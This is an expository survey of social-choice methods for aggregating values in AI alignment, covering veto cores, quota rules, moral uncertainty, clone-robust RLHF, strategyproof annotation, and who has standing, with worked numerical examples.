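For a finite list of options, Ianovski and Kondratev remove the effect of order by letting everyone veto at once. Each option starts with a capacity of 1, and everyone reduces the capacity of their least preferred remaining option at the same speed. In the running example, C runs out first, then B, leaving A. They also give a polynomial-time method for finding the whole core of a finite list. With random preferences, a fixed number of options and very many voters, the core contains half of the options on average. For continuous ranges of policies, Dong and colleagues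 consider computing or approximating the whole core an open problem.

The veto core protects sizeable minorities well but individuals very little, because its protection grows with the size of the group. Chaudhury and colleagues show that if 70% of stakeholders have identical preferences, a policy in the core must be among the best 30% for them, up to the tolerance. One stakeholder among a hundred is guaranteed only a policy that beats the worst 1%, whereas quantile fairness guarantees one that beats the worst 36.8%. In their example with ten parties, nine of them like-minded, the core raises the utility of each of the nine from 0.1 to about 0.9 but lowers the outlier's from 0.1 to about 0.01.

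Nobody can compute the volume of all possible policies for a language model. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces volume with probability under a chosen source of statements, such as a language model. A group of 30% of people can then block a statement if they all agree that statements making up more than 70% of the source's output are better. The paper's algorithm samples statements and asks people which they like least. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples and questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a statement within a tolerance ε of the core. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

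The choice of source therefore matters a great deal. In one example from Chooi and colleagues, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. That minority can block the insult even if it is small, because it prefers nearly everything else the model writes. If the model produced insults half the time, the same minority could no longer be sure of blocking them. Chooi and colleagues conclude that the source must be broadly acceptable to the people whose preferences are being combined.

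Veto rights also don't ensure that the remaining options are acceptable. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which almost everyone approves of almost every option, but the only option in the core has no approvals. They first change the rule so that people cannot help block an option they approve of, but this allows options with little support to survive. In 52 of 319 cases from the CoVal data, the modified rule kept a reply that fewer than half of the participants found acceptable.

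Their preferred version, the approval-weighted veto core, measures a group against the number of people who approve of the option instead of against everyone. A group S blocks an option that none of its members approves of if they all prefer more than a fraction

1 − |S| ÷ (number of people who approve of the option)

of the options to it. The rule also rejects any option that nobody approves of. Twenty people out of a hundred can then be sure of blocking a quarter of the options, slightly more than their proportional share, and every option that survives has the approval of at least half the people.

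At a threshold of 0.6, this version rejects C and keeps A and B. Hypothesis 4's objection to A falls exactly on the limit, so it would block A if A lost one of its three supporters. Dong and colleagues intend the rule to determine which options are permissible, leaving the choice among them to a later decision.

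## Whether the hypotheses are guesses at one truth or claims of different people

A policy that exactly meets an 80% quota fails on a fifth of the hypotheses, and how bad that is depends on what the hypotheses represent. On the truth reading, they are rival guesses at what the system should value, and at most one is right. On the conflict reading, each is the claim of a person or group, and all of them can be legitimate at once.

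Suppose a system will serve a thousand people, and the developer chooses policy B, which reaches 0.6 under every hypothesis except the fifth. If the five hypotheses are equally likely guesses at one truth, B has an 80% chance of being acceptable and a 20% chance of being bad for all thousand people. If each hypothesis instead belongs to 200 of the people, B is certain to fail 200 of them. The expected number of people failed is 200 in both cases. A study might reduce the risk in the first case by ruling out hypothesis 5, but in the second case no study would make B acceptable to the 200 people who hold that hypothesis.

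The 80% figure also depends on the list of hypotheses being complete. If there is a 10% chance that the true hypothesis is missing, B's chance of being acceptable is between 72% and 82%.

### What each reading supports

| Rule | If the hypotheses are guesses | If they are people's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights are credences | Weights are shares of influence |
| Quota of 80% | Accepts a 20% risk of failure | Leaves a fifth of people below their minimum |
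| Majority vote | Estimates the right answer | Settles a dispute |
| Unanimity | Insures against every error, however unlikely | Gives each person a veto |
| Proportional veto | Has no obvious rationale | Protects groups according to size |

If the hypotheses are guesses at one truth, the case for averaging their scores, weighted by credence, is strongest, provided the scores share a unit. A low score under hypothesis 5 matters only if hypothesis 5 is right, so it makes sense to weight that score by the chance that the hypothesis is right. Maximin ignores that chance, so a far-fetched guess can determine the policy.

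If the hypotheses are claims of different people, nothing justifies discounting a loss as unlikely, because someone will certainly bear it. This favours floors, vetoes and rules that protect the worst served. A utilitarian can still add up the claims, but then has to defend the loss to the people who bear it and can't call it a risk that probably won't happen.

The readings also call for different kinds of justification. A developer relying on the truth reading needs reason to think an output is correct, while one relying on the conflict reading needs the political legitimacy to impose it. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises a paper in which the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI (training a model against written principles) provide too little of either for controversial outputs where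 people reasonably disagree about morality. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, focuses on legitimacy and argues that AI systems should be aligned with principles that come out of fair processes.

### Majorities as evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if judges are independent and each is more often right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, a majority of them is more reliable than any one. Take five judges who are each right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

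10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

With 101 such judges, the majority would be wrong on fewer than one in ten thousand questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, think this conclusion has misled people, because real judges share evidence even if they never speak to each other. If camera footage shows a murderer who looks exactly like the innocent defendant, nearly every juror will wrongly vote to convict.

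Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's premises with weaker ones. They assume that judges are independent only given the problem they face, and that their reliability varies from problem to problem. They also assume that problems that help judges are at least as common as problems that mislead them to the same degree. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on three quarters of questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 74.6% of the time, and adding judges never raises this above 75%. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups still do better in general, but the groups' accuracy doesn't approach 100%.

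Five hypotheses written by one team, or generated by one language model, are therefore probably much weaker evidence than five independent opinions. Hypotheses 1 to 3 in the running example give identical scores. Their agreement is evidence if three teams arrived at them separately, but not if someone copied the first one twice. On the conflict reading, the number of people who hold a view matters, so three people have three claims even if they all got the view from the same newspaper.

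Weighting people by reliability is also sensible for estimating a fact, but it would be a perverse way to treat their claims to decent service. When judges are independent and the two options are symmetric, the best voting rule weights each judge by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of being right. A judge with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and outvotes five judges with p = 0.6, who get 0.41 each. A judge who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

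### A true reward behind noisy teachers

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, build the truth reading into a formal model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Here a reward is a weighted sum of features, and teacher i's weights are

wᵢ = w* + noise

where w* is the true list of weights. Each teacher follows the policy that is best under their own weights, and the learner sees only what they do. Noothigattu and colleagues borrow a defence of this from Rawls, who compared moral judgment to grammar. Competent speakers share the rules of a language but make slips, and people might share moral rules in the same way.

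A simple benchmark is to pick a teacher at random and follow that teacher's policy throughout. Under fairly weak assumptions about the noise, this policy falls short of the best one by a bounded amount. The gap doesn't close as teachers are added, because some teachers are always following mistaken policies. Two standard algorithms that match the teachers' average behaviour do about as well as the benchmark.

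No method can do better in the worst case, even with infinitely many teachers. The proof uses three actions, one that balances two features and two that are each strong on only one of them. The balanced action is truly best, but for any continuous noise distribution, some setting of the feature values leads a third of the teachers to choose each action. Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more features so that a different list of true weights makes a different action best but still splits the teachers evenly among the three, which means the learner sees the same data in both cases.

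When the data do identify the best action, the truth reading can support it even if only a minority of teachers took it. For problems with a single state and bell-curve noise, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the true weights that would best explain the observed mix of choices. In simulations with 500 teachers, this search often found the best action in every run, even though that action was not the most popular one.

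The noisy-teacher model fits badly if the teachers really conflict. Suppose half of them give a weight of +1 to replies that take a side and half give −1. If the noise is assumed to average zero, the natural estimate of the true weight is near 0, a view no teacher holds. Noothigattu and colleagues assume like-minded teachers partly because a policy pooled from very different rewards might not be coherent. Alamdari and colleagues do not assume a true reward and instead treat each reward function as a subjective preference. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the noisy-teacher model because it treats annotators as interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues point out. They add that this has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

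The two kinds of model can still select the same policy. If the noise averaged zero and the learner could see the teachers' rewards directly, adding them up would recover the true reward, so the utilitarian sum would be right under both models. But a teacher far from the average is mistaken if the rewards are guesses at one truth, and badly served if they are the claims of different people.

### Several hypotheses for each person

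Both readings often apply, because people disagree and the developer is also unsure what each of them wants. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the related idea that voters can be wrong about their own preferences.

Suppose a developer has ten equally weighted hypotheses, eight about what Ana wants and two about what Ben wants. Policy P scores 0.9 under every hypothesis about Ana and 0.1 under both hypotheses about Ben. If a policy must score at least 0.6 under 80% of the hypotheses, P passes, even though it fails Ben whichever hypothesis about him is right. Ana has four times as much influence as Ben only because the developer wrote down more guesses about her.

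The remedy is to aggregate in two stages:

1. Within each person, treat the hypotheses as guesses and work out the chance that the policy is acceptable to that person, or its expected score.
2. Between people, treat the results as claims and apply a rule suited to conflict.

P is certain to be acceptable to Ana and certain to be unacceptable to Ben, so it fails any rule that protects both. A policy Q that scores 0.6 under all ten hypotheses passes. The averages also change. Pooling the ten hypotheses gives P 0.74 and Q 0.6, but averaging within each person first lowers P to 0.5 and leaves Q at 0.6.

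For a sum, weights are enough to fix this. If Ana and Ben count equally, each of her hypotheses gets a weight of 1/16 and each of his gets 1/4. A quota also requires deciding whether each person must have an 80% chance of finding the policy acceptable, or whether there must be an 80% chance that everyone does. The second requirement is stricter. If the developer's errors about different people are independent, a policy that gives each person an 80% chance has only a 64% chance of satisfying both people in a group of two, and about an 11% chance of satisfying everyone in a group of ten.

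### My Favourite Theory

Philosophers have studied the truth reading as moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that the right rule for combining moral theories depends on how much information the theories provide. By default they maximise expected choiceworthiness, but they use other rules where that expectation isn't well defined, for instance where a theory only ranks the options.

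A simpler answer, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one finds most credible. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue that this gives consistent choices over time without comparing units between theories. With 40% credence in hypothesis 5 and 15% in each of the others, My Favourite Theory selects C, the best policy under hypothesis 5.

That result depends on how the developer counts theories. Hypotheses 1 to 3 agree about A, B and C. If they count as one theory, it has a credence of 45% and A wins. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's test, two versions count as one theory only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which they would prescribe different things. One foreseeable disagreement between hypotheses 1 to 3, on a matter unrelated to the present choice, could therefore switch the decision from A to C.

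Another standard objection is that the rule ignores the stakes. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* argues that a decision should reflect both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake according to it. Defenders of the rule can answer that comparing stakes between theories requires an exchange rate that nobody has.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) gives up his earlier position because that answer doesn't help in one case. Someone has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and expects a new argument to raise their credence in one of them to 0.6, but doesn't know which one. They will then choose between "up", worth 5 according to the newly favoured theory and 1 according to the other, and "down", worth 4 according to both. Under My Favourite Theory, they choose "up" whichever theory the argument favours.

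Suppose the first theory is true. The news favours it with probability 0.6, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. The calculation for the second theory is the same. Following the favourite is therefore worse by both theories' standards, and showing this doesn't require comparing their units. Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to the Borda count and variance normalisation.

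This seems a decisive objection to applying the rule afresh to every choice. It is a weaker objection to applying the rule once to choose a complete policy, since the policy that is best under one theory can't be worse than another policy under every theory. But developers release updates, and the problem returns if they change the favourite with each update. If the hypotheses are the claims of different people, the rule is hard to defend in any form, because it gives the largest group everything.

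### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different answer in 2009, crediting joint work with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the credence one gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides.

Under plain majority voting, a theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes always wins.

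For example, theory 1 might have 60% of the seats and theory 2 40%, with two issues open. By theory 1's standards, winning the first issue is worth 1 and winning the second is worth 10. By theory 2's standards, the values are reversed. Under plain majority voting, theory 1's delegates could win both votes for a total of 11, so they have no reason to bargain. If they instead expect to win each issue with probability 0.6, their expected total is 6.6, and theory 2's delegates expect 4.4. Both sides then do better if each concedes the issue it cares less about, because each gets 10.

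Unlike My Favourite Theory, the parliament responds to stakes, but each delegate weighs them only on their own theory's scale. This responsiveness helps little when there is only one decision. In the running example, every lottery over A, B and C is Pareto optimal, so no trade would benefit all the delegates.

The main objection is that the proposal is incomplete. It doesn't specify how the delegates bargain, what they expect if talks fail or which issues they consider together, all of which affect the resulting policy. The delegates must also hold a false belief about how votes are decided. And it is unclear why compromising between theories would be the best response to uncertainty if only one of them is true. Compromise makes more sense between people, who can actually negotiate and whose claims remain valid after the vote.

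### Learning more, or waiting

With the same credences, A has the highest expected score, 0.56. If the developer could first find out which hypothesis is right, it would choose A, B or C accordingly and expect 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.755. Perfect information would therefore raise the expected score by 0.195, which is more than the difference between A and C. A real study would raise it by less because its information would be imperfect.

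This favours gathering evidence, but not necessarily delaying the release. A developer that can replace the policy later can run A in the meantime. Waiting is better if a mistake would be irreversible, if deployment would make the truth harder to discover, or if the current system does better than A.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies how to gather such evidence efficiently, using an algorithm that chooses which teacher to ask next. The teachers are noisy, with known levels of reliability, and the learner's beliefs provably converge to the true reward function, which the proof assumes exists. If the teachers want different things, the choice of whom to ask affects whose values the system learns.

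*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a rule for when a system should not act on its own judgment. The developer simulates a policy many times, drawing new values and circumstances each time, and estimates how often the result breaks a constraint. If the frequency exceeds a cap, the system blocks the policy or refers the decision to people. Suppose the constraint is a score of at least 0.6 and the cap is 20%. A breaks the constraint 55% of the time, B 40% and C 100%, and no mixture does better than B, so the developer would have to refer the choice to people. Duffey leaves the cap to the institution in charge and accepts that setting any cap involves a value judgment.

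If the hypotheses are claims of different people, evidence can correct factual mistakes and reveal what people would accept, but the claims remain even when everyone is fully informed. If the credences are population shares, the 0.755 becomes the average score when each group gets its own best policy, so the gain comes from deploying several policies instead of from learning which one is right. Delay helps only if the developer uses the time to build a better option or negotiate.

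### Telling the readings apart

The wording of a question is one clue to whether people's answers are guesses at one truth or expressions of their own preferences. Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union with asking whether membership is "better" for the country. The 2016 referendum question was about what the country "should" do, which fits either reading. A developer that asks annotators which reply they prefer has weak grounds for treating the answers as evidence about which reply is better.

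Asking people the same question more than once helps separate error from disagreement. If people often reverse their own answers, much of the variation is noise. If two groups consistently give opposite answers, random error can't explain the split, though one group may still be mistaken.

The most informative test is to give both sides the same facts. A safety team and a hospital might disagree about when a chatbot should refuse because they have different beliefs about how many patients its harmful replies would injure, and a trial could settle that. If they agree on every number and the hospital still rejects the stricter chatbot because its patients face the delays, the dispute is about who should bear a burden. This test can still mislead, since people can converge because one side has more status, or stay apart because each trusts a different unreliable source.

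When the tests leave doubt, a developer who treats noise as conflict protects errors and lowers the policy's average quality. The opposite mistake leaves people below their minimum, and their shortfall appears in the developer's figures as measurement error. That mistake is probably harder to notice, which is a reason to presume conflict when the people who would lose have to live with the system.

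Some disputes combine questions that need to be considered separately. In the CoVal data, participants disagreed about how a chatbot should answer a question about universal basic income. Whether a basic income would help the economy is largely an empirical question, but economists have no special authority over whether the chatbot should argue for one side, which concerns how it treats its users.

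## Who decides which hypotheses count, and how the list can be manipulated

Before any rule can combine the hypotheses, someone has to list them and choose the weights and the options. The result can depend on these choices as much as on the rule, and people who understand the rule can manipulate the choices to get the result they want.

### Listing a hypothesis more than once

Suppose the developer enters hypothesis 5 three times, perhaps because three teams submitted it under different names. The list grows from five entries to seven. If the developer instead merges hypotheses 1 to 3 into one because they give identical scores, the list has three entries.

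| Rule | Original list | Hyp. 5 listed three times | Hyps. 1–3 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | A | B and C tie |
| Borda count | A | A | All three tie |
| Maximal lottery | A | 1/7 A, 1/7 B, 5/7 C | 1/3 each |
| Four-fifths quota at 0.6, highest sum | 20% A, 80% B | No policy qualifies | No policy qualifies |
| Product of scores, single policies | A | C | C |
| Maximin | C | C | C |

With the longer list, the sum still selects A, with 3.8 against 3.5 for C. It would switch to C only if hypothesis 5 had at least five entries. Majority voting changes with fewer entries. The longer list already produces a cycle in which A beats B by six votes to one, B beats C by four to three, and C beats A by four to three. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each policy a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin between A and B is five and the other two margins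 are one each, so C gets 5/7.

The quota rule is the most fragile here. Six of the seven entries must now accept the policy, but at most four can, because no mixture of A, B and C reaches 0.6 under hypothesis 5. A single extra copy would have blocked every release. Neither change affects maximin.

Copies of a hypothesis should count separately if they are the claims of different people, but not if they repeat one guess or one person's claim. The list alone doesn't show which is the case, so the developer needs a record of who stands behind each entry.

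Rewording makes manipulation harder to prevent, since a campaign could submit fifty slightly different versions of one criterion. A developer could give less weight to any hypothesis that closely resembles others. This sensibly avoids counting one guess fifty times, but when the hypotheses represent people's claims, it would reduce the influence of everyone who holds a common view.

### Near-copies of an option

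Adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner. With the original list, A leads B by 7 points to 5 under the Borda count. Suppose someone adds three slightly worse versions of B, and every hypothesis ranks them just below B. Each new version adds five points to B's score, because B ranks above it under all five hypotheses, but only four to A's, because hypothesis 4 ranks A last. B then wins by 20 points to 19.

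Adding near-copies of one policy can also help a different policy. Three near-copies of C make B the winner, by 17 to 16, because B beats C under four hypotheses and A beats C under only three.

Reward models share this weakness because ordinary RLHF ranks replies roughly by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models make it worse because a model's replies to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings of each answer in the training data depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the replies, yet it can affect the learned rewards as if it were evidence about people's preferences.

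Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that a better method should guarantee that adding a reply sufficiently close to an existing one changes existing rewards only slightly, and that the two close replies get nearly equal rewards. They prove that the standard method does not guarantee this, even with perfect data on how often people prefer each reply to every other.

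Their remedy represents each reply as a point in a space of possible replies. The weight w(y) of a reply is the share of that space that lies closer to y than to any other reply in the data. Training then minimises

−Σ w(y) × w(z) × P(y ≻ z) × ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(y) × r(y)²

where P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and the first sum runs over pairs of replies. The last term, with a small positive λ, keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The trained rewards rank replies by their weighted average win rate, so a crowd of near-copies counts for about as much as one opponent.

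Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Replies at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the third reply at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, a little more than the 0.375 the original had alone. If all replies had equal weights, the copy would have raised that share from a third to a half. A closer copy changes the weights less, and with one at (0.99, 1), the pair would have about 0.38.

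In the example with near-copies of C, suppose A and B each have a weight of one third, and C and its copies share the remaining third. If a reply compared with itself counts as a tie, A's weighted win rate is 63% and B's is 50%, the same as before anyone added the copies.

The remedy barely works on the copies of B. B wins every comparison with its own copies, which brings its win rate to 62.5%, just below A's 63.3%. The theorem rules out such one-sided results by assuming that people's rewards change only gradually between nearby replies, so their choices between near-copies are close to even. This assumption will sometimes fail. For example, two replies about a drug could differ only in the word "not" and lie close together in the space, although one is dangerous.

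Procaccia and colleagues also assume that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair of replies. Many developers instead generate a new pair each time they ask an annotator to compare replies, so a reply may appear in only one comparison. Grouping similar replies first might help, but the result would then depend on how they were grouped.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method by having a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who gave different importance to food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding near-copies to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the reweighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur outside a proof, but they draw no conclusion about how common it is.

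The developer still has to choose the space of replies and how to measure distance within it. Halpern and colleagues describe this as moving the work from detecting duplicates to deciding when two replies count as close. A very unusual reply can also get a large weight, because it represents a big region that contains no other reply.

### How the developer lists the actions

When the developer lists two wordings of a refusal as separate actions, volume ranks change, as the toy chatbot showed, and the policy that a rule selects can change too. Suppose a chatbot has one state and two actions, answer and refuse. One stakeholder always wants an answer and the other always wants a refusal. If the chatbot answers with probability x, its volume rank is x for the first stakeholder and 1 − x for the second. The quantile-fair policy, which maximizes the lower rank, answers half the time.

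Now the developer lists a polite refusal and a brief refusal as separate actions, although neither stakeholder cares about the difference. The possible policies no longer form a line segment. They form a triangle, and most of its area represents policies that usually refuse. The share of the triangle in which the chatbot answers with probability above x is (1 − x)². The ranks are therefore

1 − (1 − x)² for the stakeholder who wants answers, and (1 − x)² for the one who wants refusals.

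They are equal when (1 − x)² = ½, or x ≈ 0.29. The quantile-fair policy now answers 29% of the time and refuses 71%. With ten wordings of the refusal, it would answer only about 7% of the time. Each stakeholder's rank is still 50% in every version, so the ranks do not reflect the change.

The proportional veto core moves in the same way. Each of the two stakeholders can veto half of the volume, and only the policy that splits the volume in half survives both vetoes.

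Maximin on scores from 0 to 1 would select an even split no matter how many wordings the developer listed, because the best and worst policies stay the same. Alamdari and colleagues' volume ranks prevent rescaling from affecting the result, but they let whoever defines the actions affect it.

A developer can merge actions that have the same consequences and the same reward under every hypothesis. That would fix the example, but few actions in a real system are exactly equivalent. The developer could also measure policies by their probability under some chosen source instead of by volume, as Chooi and colleagues do for written statements, but the result would then depend on the choice of source.

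### Misreporting to the rule

The people who hold the hypotheses can also give false reports about themselves. Under the four-fifths quota, as shown earlier, the holder of hypothesis 4 can raise their own score from 0.6 to 0.7 by claiming a threshold of 0.7. The developer then deploys B alone instead of the lottery of 20% A and 80% B, which lowers the scores under hypotheses 1 to 3 from 0.76 to 0.70 and the score under hypothesis 5 from 0.12 to 0.10. The holder needs to know something about the options to do this, because claiming a threshold above 0.7 would leave no policy that meets the quota.

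The holder of hypothesis 5 can gain by understating their threshold. Their true threshold is 0.6, which no available policy meets, so the developer leaves the hypothesis out. If they claim to need only 0.3, a lottery of two thirds A and one third C meets the quota under hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and 5. The developer chooses this lottery because its total is 3.1, compared with 3.0 for the original lottery. The holder's score rises from 0.12 to 0.30, while the score under hypothesis 4 drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

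*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem when annotators compare replies. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In their model, each annotator scores a reply by a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants the highest average score.

In one of their examples, the first of two annotators cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Reply a has half a unit of each. Reply b has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, a wins with a total score of 1 against 0.75. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. The reported totals then become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so b wins. The first annotator's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from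 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works when the developer maximises the lowest score instead of the total.

A single dishonest annotator can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which an almost worthless reply scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about. One annotator, who likes this reply very slightly, claims to care about that feature as strongly as the system allows, and the reply wins. The case depends on the honest annotators reporting weak preferences. If there are four of them, each reports only a quarter of the permitted strength, so one annotator reporting at full strength can match all four.

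#### The cost of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no annotator can gain by lying, will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average score.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if a strategyproof voting rule picks a single winner and at least three options can win, the rule always follows one fixed voter. Allan Gibbard later showed that a randomised strategyproof rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter or chooses between two fixed options.

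Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite reply, which is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. A compromise reply is worth nearly 1 to each of the ten, so its total score is almost 10. A rule that follows any one annotator selects that person's favourite, which has a total score of about 1. A rule that can choose only between two fixed replies will probably miss the compromise if there are many candidates.

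This is a worst case. If the annotators largely agree, following one of them may make the policy only slightly worse. The theorem also covers only methods that must work for every possible set of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore restrict the problem and propose a method based on medians.

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights from that person's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
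2. For each feature, take the median of the weights across annotators. The margins of error produce a set of possible medians.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score under the least favourable medians in that set.

If three annotators give a feature weights of −2, 1 and 3, the median is 1. The annotator at 3 could claim 300 without changing it. The annotator at −2 could change it only by claiming more than 1, which would move the median further from −2. Either person's exaggeration would shift an average.

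When a policy has several features, using medians prevents manipulation only if the developer can set the average level of each feature independently. With perfect estimates, the method then becomes a majority vote on each feature. The policy has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest, and no annotator can gain by lying. With imperfect estimates, an annotator can gain slightly by lying, on the order of √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons per annotator. The gain can be larger if those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

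Independence is a demanding requirement. A developer mixing the strict and lenient chatbots cannot set harm and refusals separately, and in the example with detail and warmth, more of one means less of the other. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover many of the conflicts that make combining hypotheses difficult.

The method also has a cost in welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that its average score falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of the order of

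√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as more annotators take part, but the second grows unless each of them also answers many more questions. With 100 annotators and 10 features, n has to exceed 100,000 before the second term falls below 1, constants aside. This is an upper bound, and the actual loss could be much smaller.

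The first term also assumes that the median approaches the average as the group grows. This is true if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it −3, the median is 1 and the average is −0.6, however many people take part. Because the method resists exaggeration by ignoring strength of preference, it also gives no extra weight to people who honestly have more at stake.

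### Who has standing

Even if everyone is honest, a developer must decide whose values to include. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) separates three decisions that any system for combining values requires: standing (who or what counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the results). The rules in the previous sections mostly concern aggregation.

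Baum argues that a process can only reconsider who counts by following rules that someone gave it at the start, so developers cannot leave that decision entirely to the system. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere gained the vote because an electorate of men voted to give it to them.

Who has standing can matter even for ordinary products. If a self-driving car learns its driving style from its passengers, other people on the road and people who breathe its exhaust have no standing. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13% depending on their programming, which is a large amount across a worldwide fleet. Excluding children under 15 would leave out about a quarter of humanity. Many children have parents to speak for them, but future generations and animals would depend on proxies, whom someone would have to choose.

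If AI systems had standing, copying them would become a way to win votes, because one system could exist in enough copies to outvote all humans. Baum thinks excluding AI systems just to avoid losing would arguably be unjust, and compares it to apartheid South Africa, but including them could give them control of the process. This is the same problem as listing hypothesis 5 three times, except that each copy of an AI system might have a real claim to be counted.

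Different ways of measuring one person's values can also produce different hypotheses. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. Either could be said to reflect her true values, so the developer influences the result by choosing how to measure them. The way people are grouped can also change the result, as it does in gerrymandered voting districts. Merging hypotheses 1 to 3 did this on a small scale by turning three votes into one.

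Seth Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers people who try to exploit these decisions, and warns that they could even change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. He doesn't regard every attempt to influence the result as wrong. The campaign for women's votes, for example, also changed the electorate. He proposes using ethics to tell good manipulation from bad, and governance to act on the difference. The developer therefore needs some moral view that doesn't come from the aggregation. K. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that combining people's views only moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often to a place where they are harder to see.

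### Excluding some hypotheses outright

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should refuse to represent some values, however many people hold them. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly and about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. They also point to widespread support for caste segregation in marriage and to majorities in many countries that reject homosexuality. A system that reflected these views where they are common would endorse practices that the large AI companies publicly oppose.

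One proposal is to set a floor that no preference can override. The system should aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this floor, it should allow a good deal of pluralism in language and manners, and on questions such as economic growth versus conservation.

Excluding a hypothesis has the largest effect under rules that protect every hypothesis. If the developer deletes hypothesis 5 from the running example, maximin switches from C to B, and a unanimous threshold of 0.6 becomes achievable. The sum selects A with or without hypothesis 5. The protective rules therefore give a developer the strongest incentive to call an inconvenient stakeholder's values illegitimate.

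The main reply is that whoever defines what is unacceptable will not be neutral. Baum makes this point about the proposal to leave out "antisocial" people. Ideas of madness and deviance have changed greatly over time, and today's may also be wrong. Critics can add that a minimum standard written by a few researchers lacks the legitimacy of a democratic decision, or that accuracy, honesty and the rule of law are the values of one culture.

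Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair process can still produce bad norms, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of the annotators the company happened to pay. They accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but defend it by arguing that each part is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

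This is a good defence of accuracy, since no number of votes should make a chatbot give the wrong dose of a drug, but a weaker defence of excluding the practices that Kazeev and Phan use to motivate their case. Hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a system could describe the practice accurately and honestly while endorsing it. Evidence of harm to children counts against such advice on grounds of competence only after someone has decided to measure the child's health. Kazeev and Phan treat a contested choice of goal like this as a legitimate matter for pluralism. Excluding these values therefore requires a further moral premise, perhaps about children's rights, that the four benchmarks don't provide.

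Practical concerns can also favor a short list. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that representing a very diverse population makes training more costly and easier to corrupt, and suggest focusing on a core of perhaps 30 values drawn from human rights. Their numbers are illustrative, and choosing the 30 is again a decision about standing.

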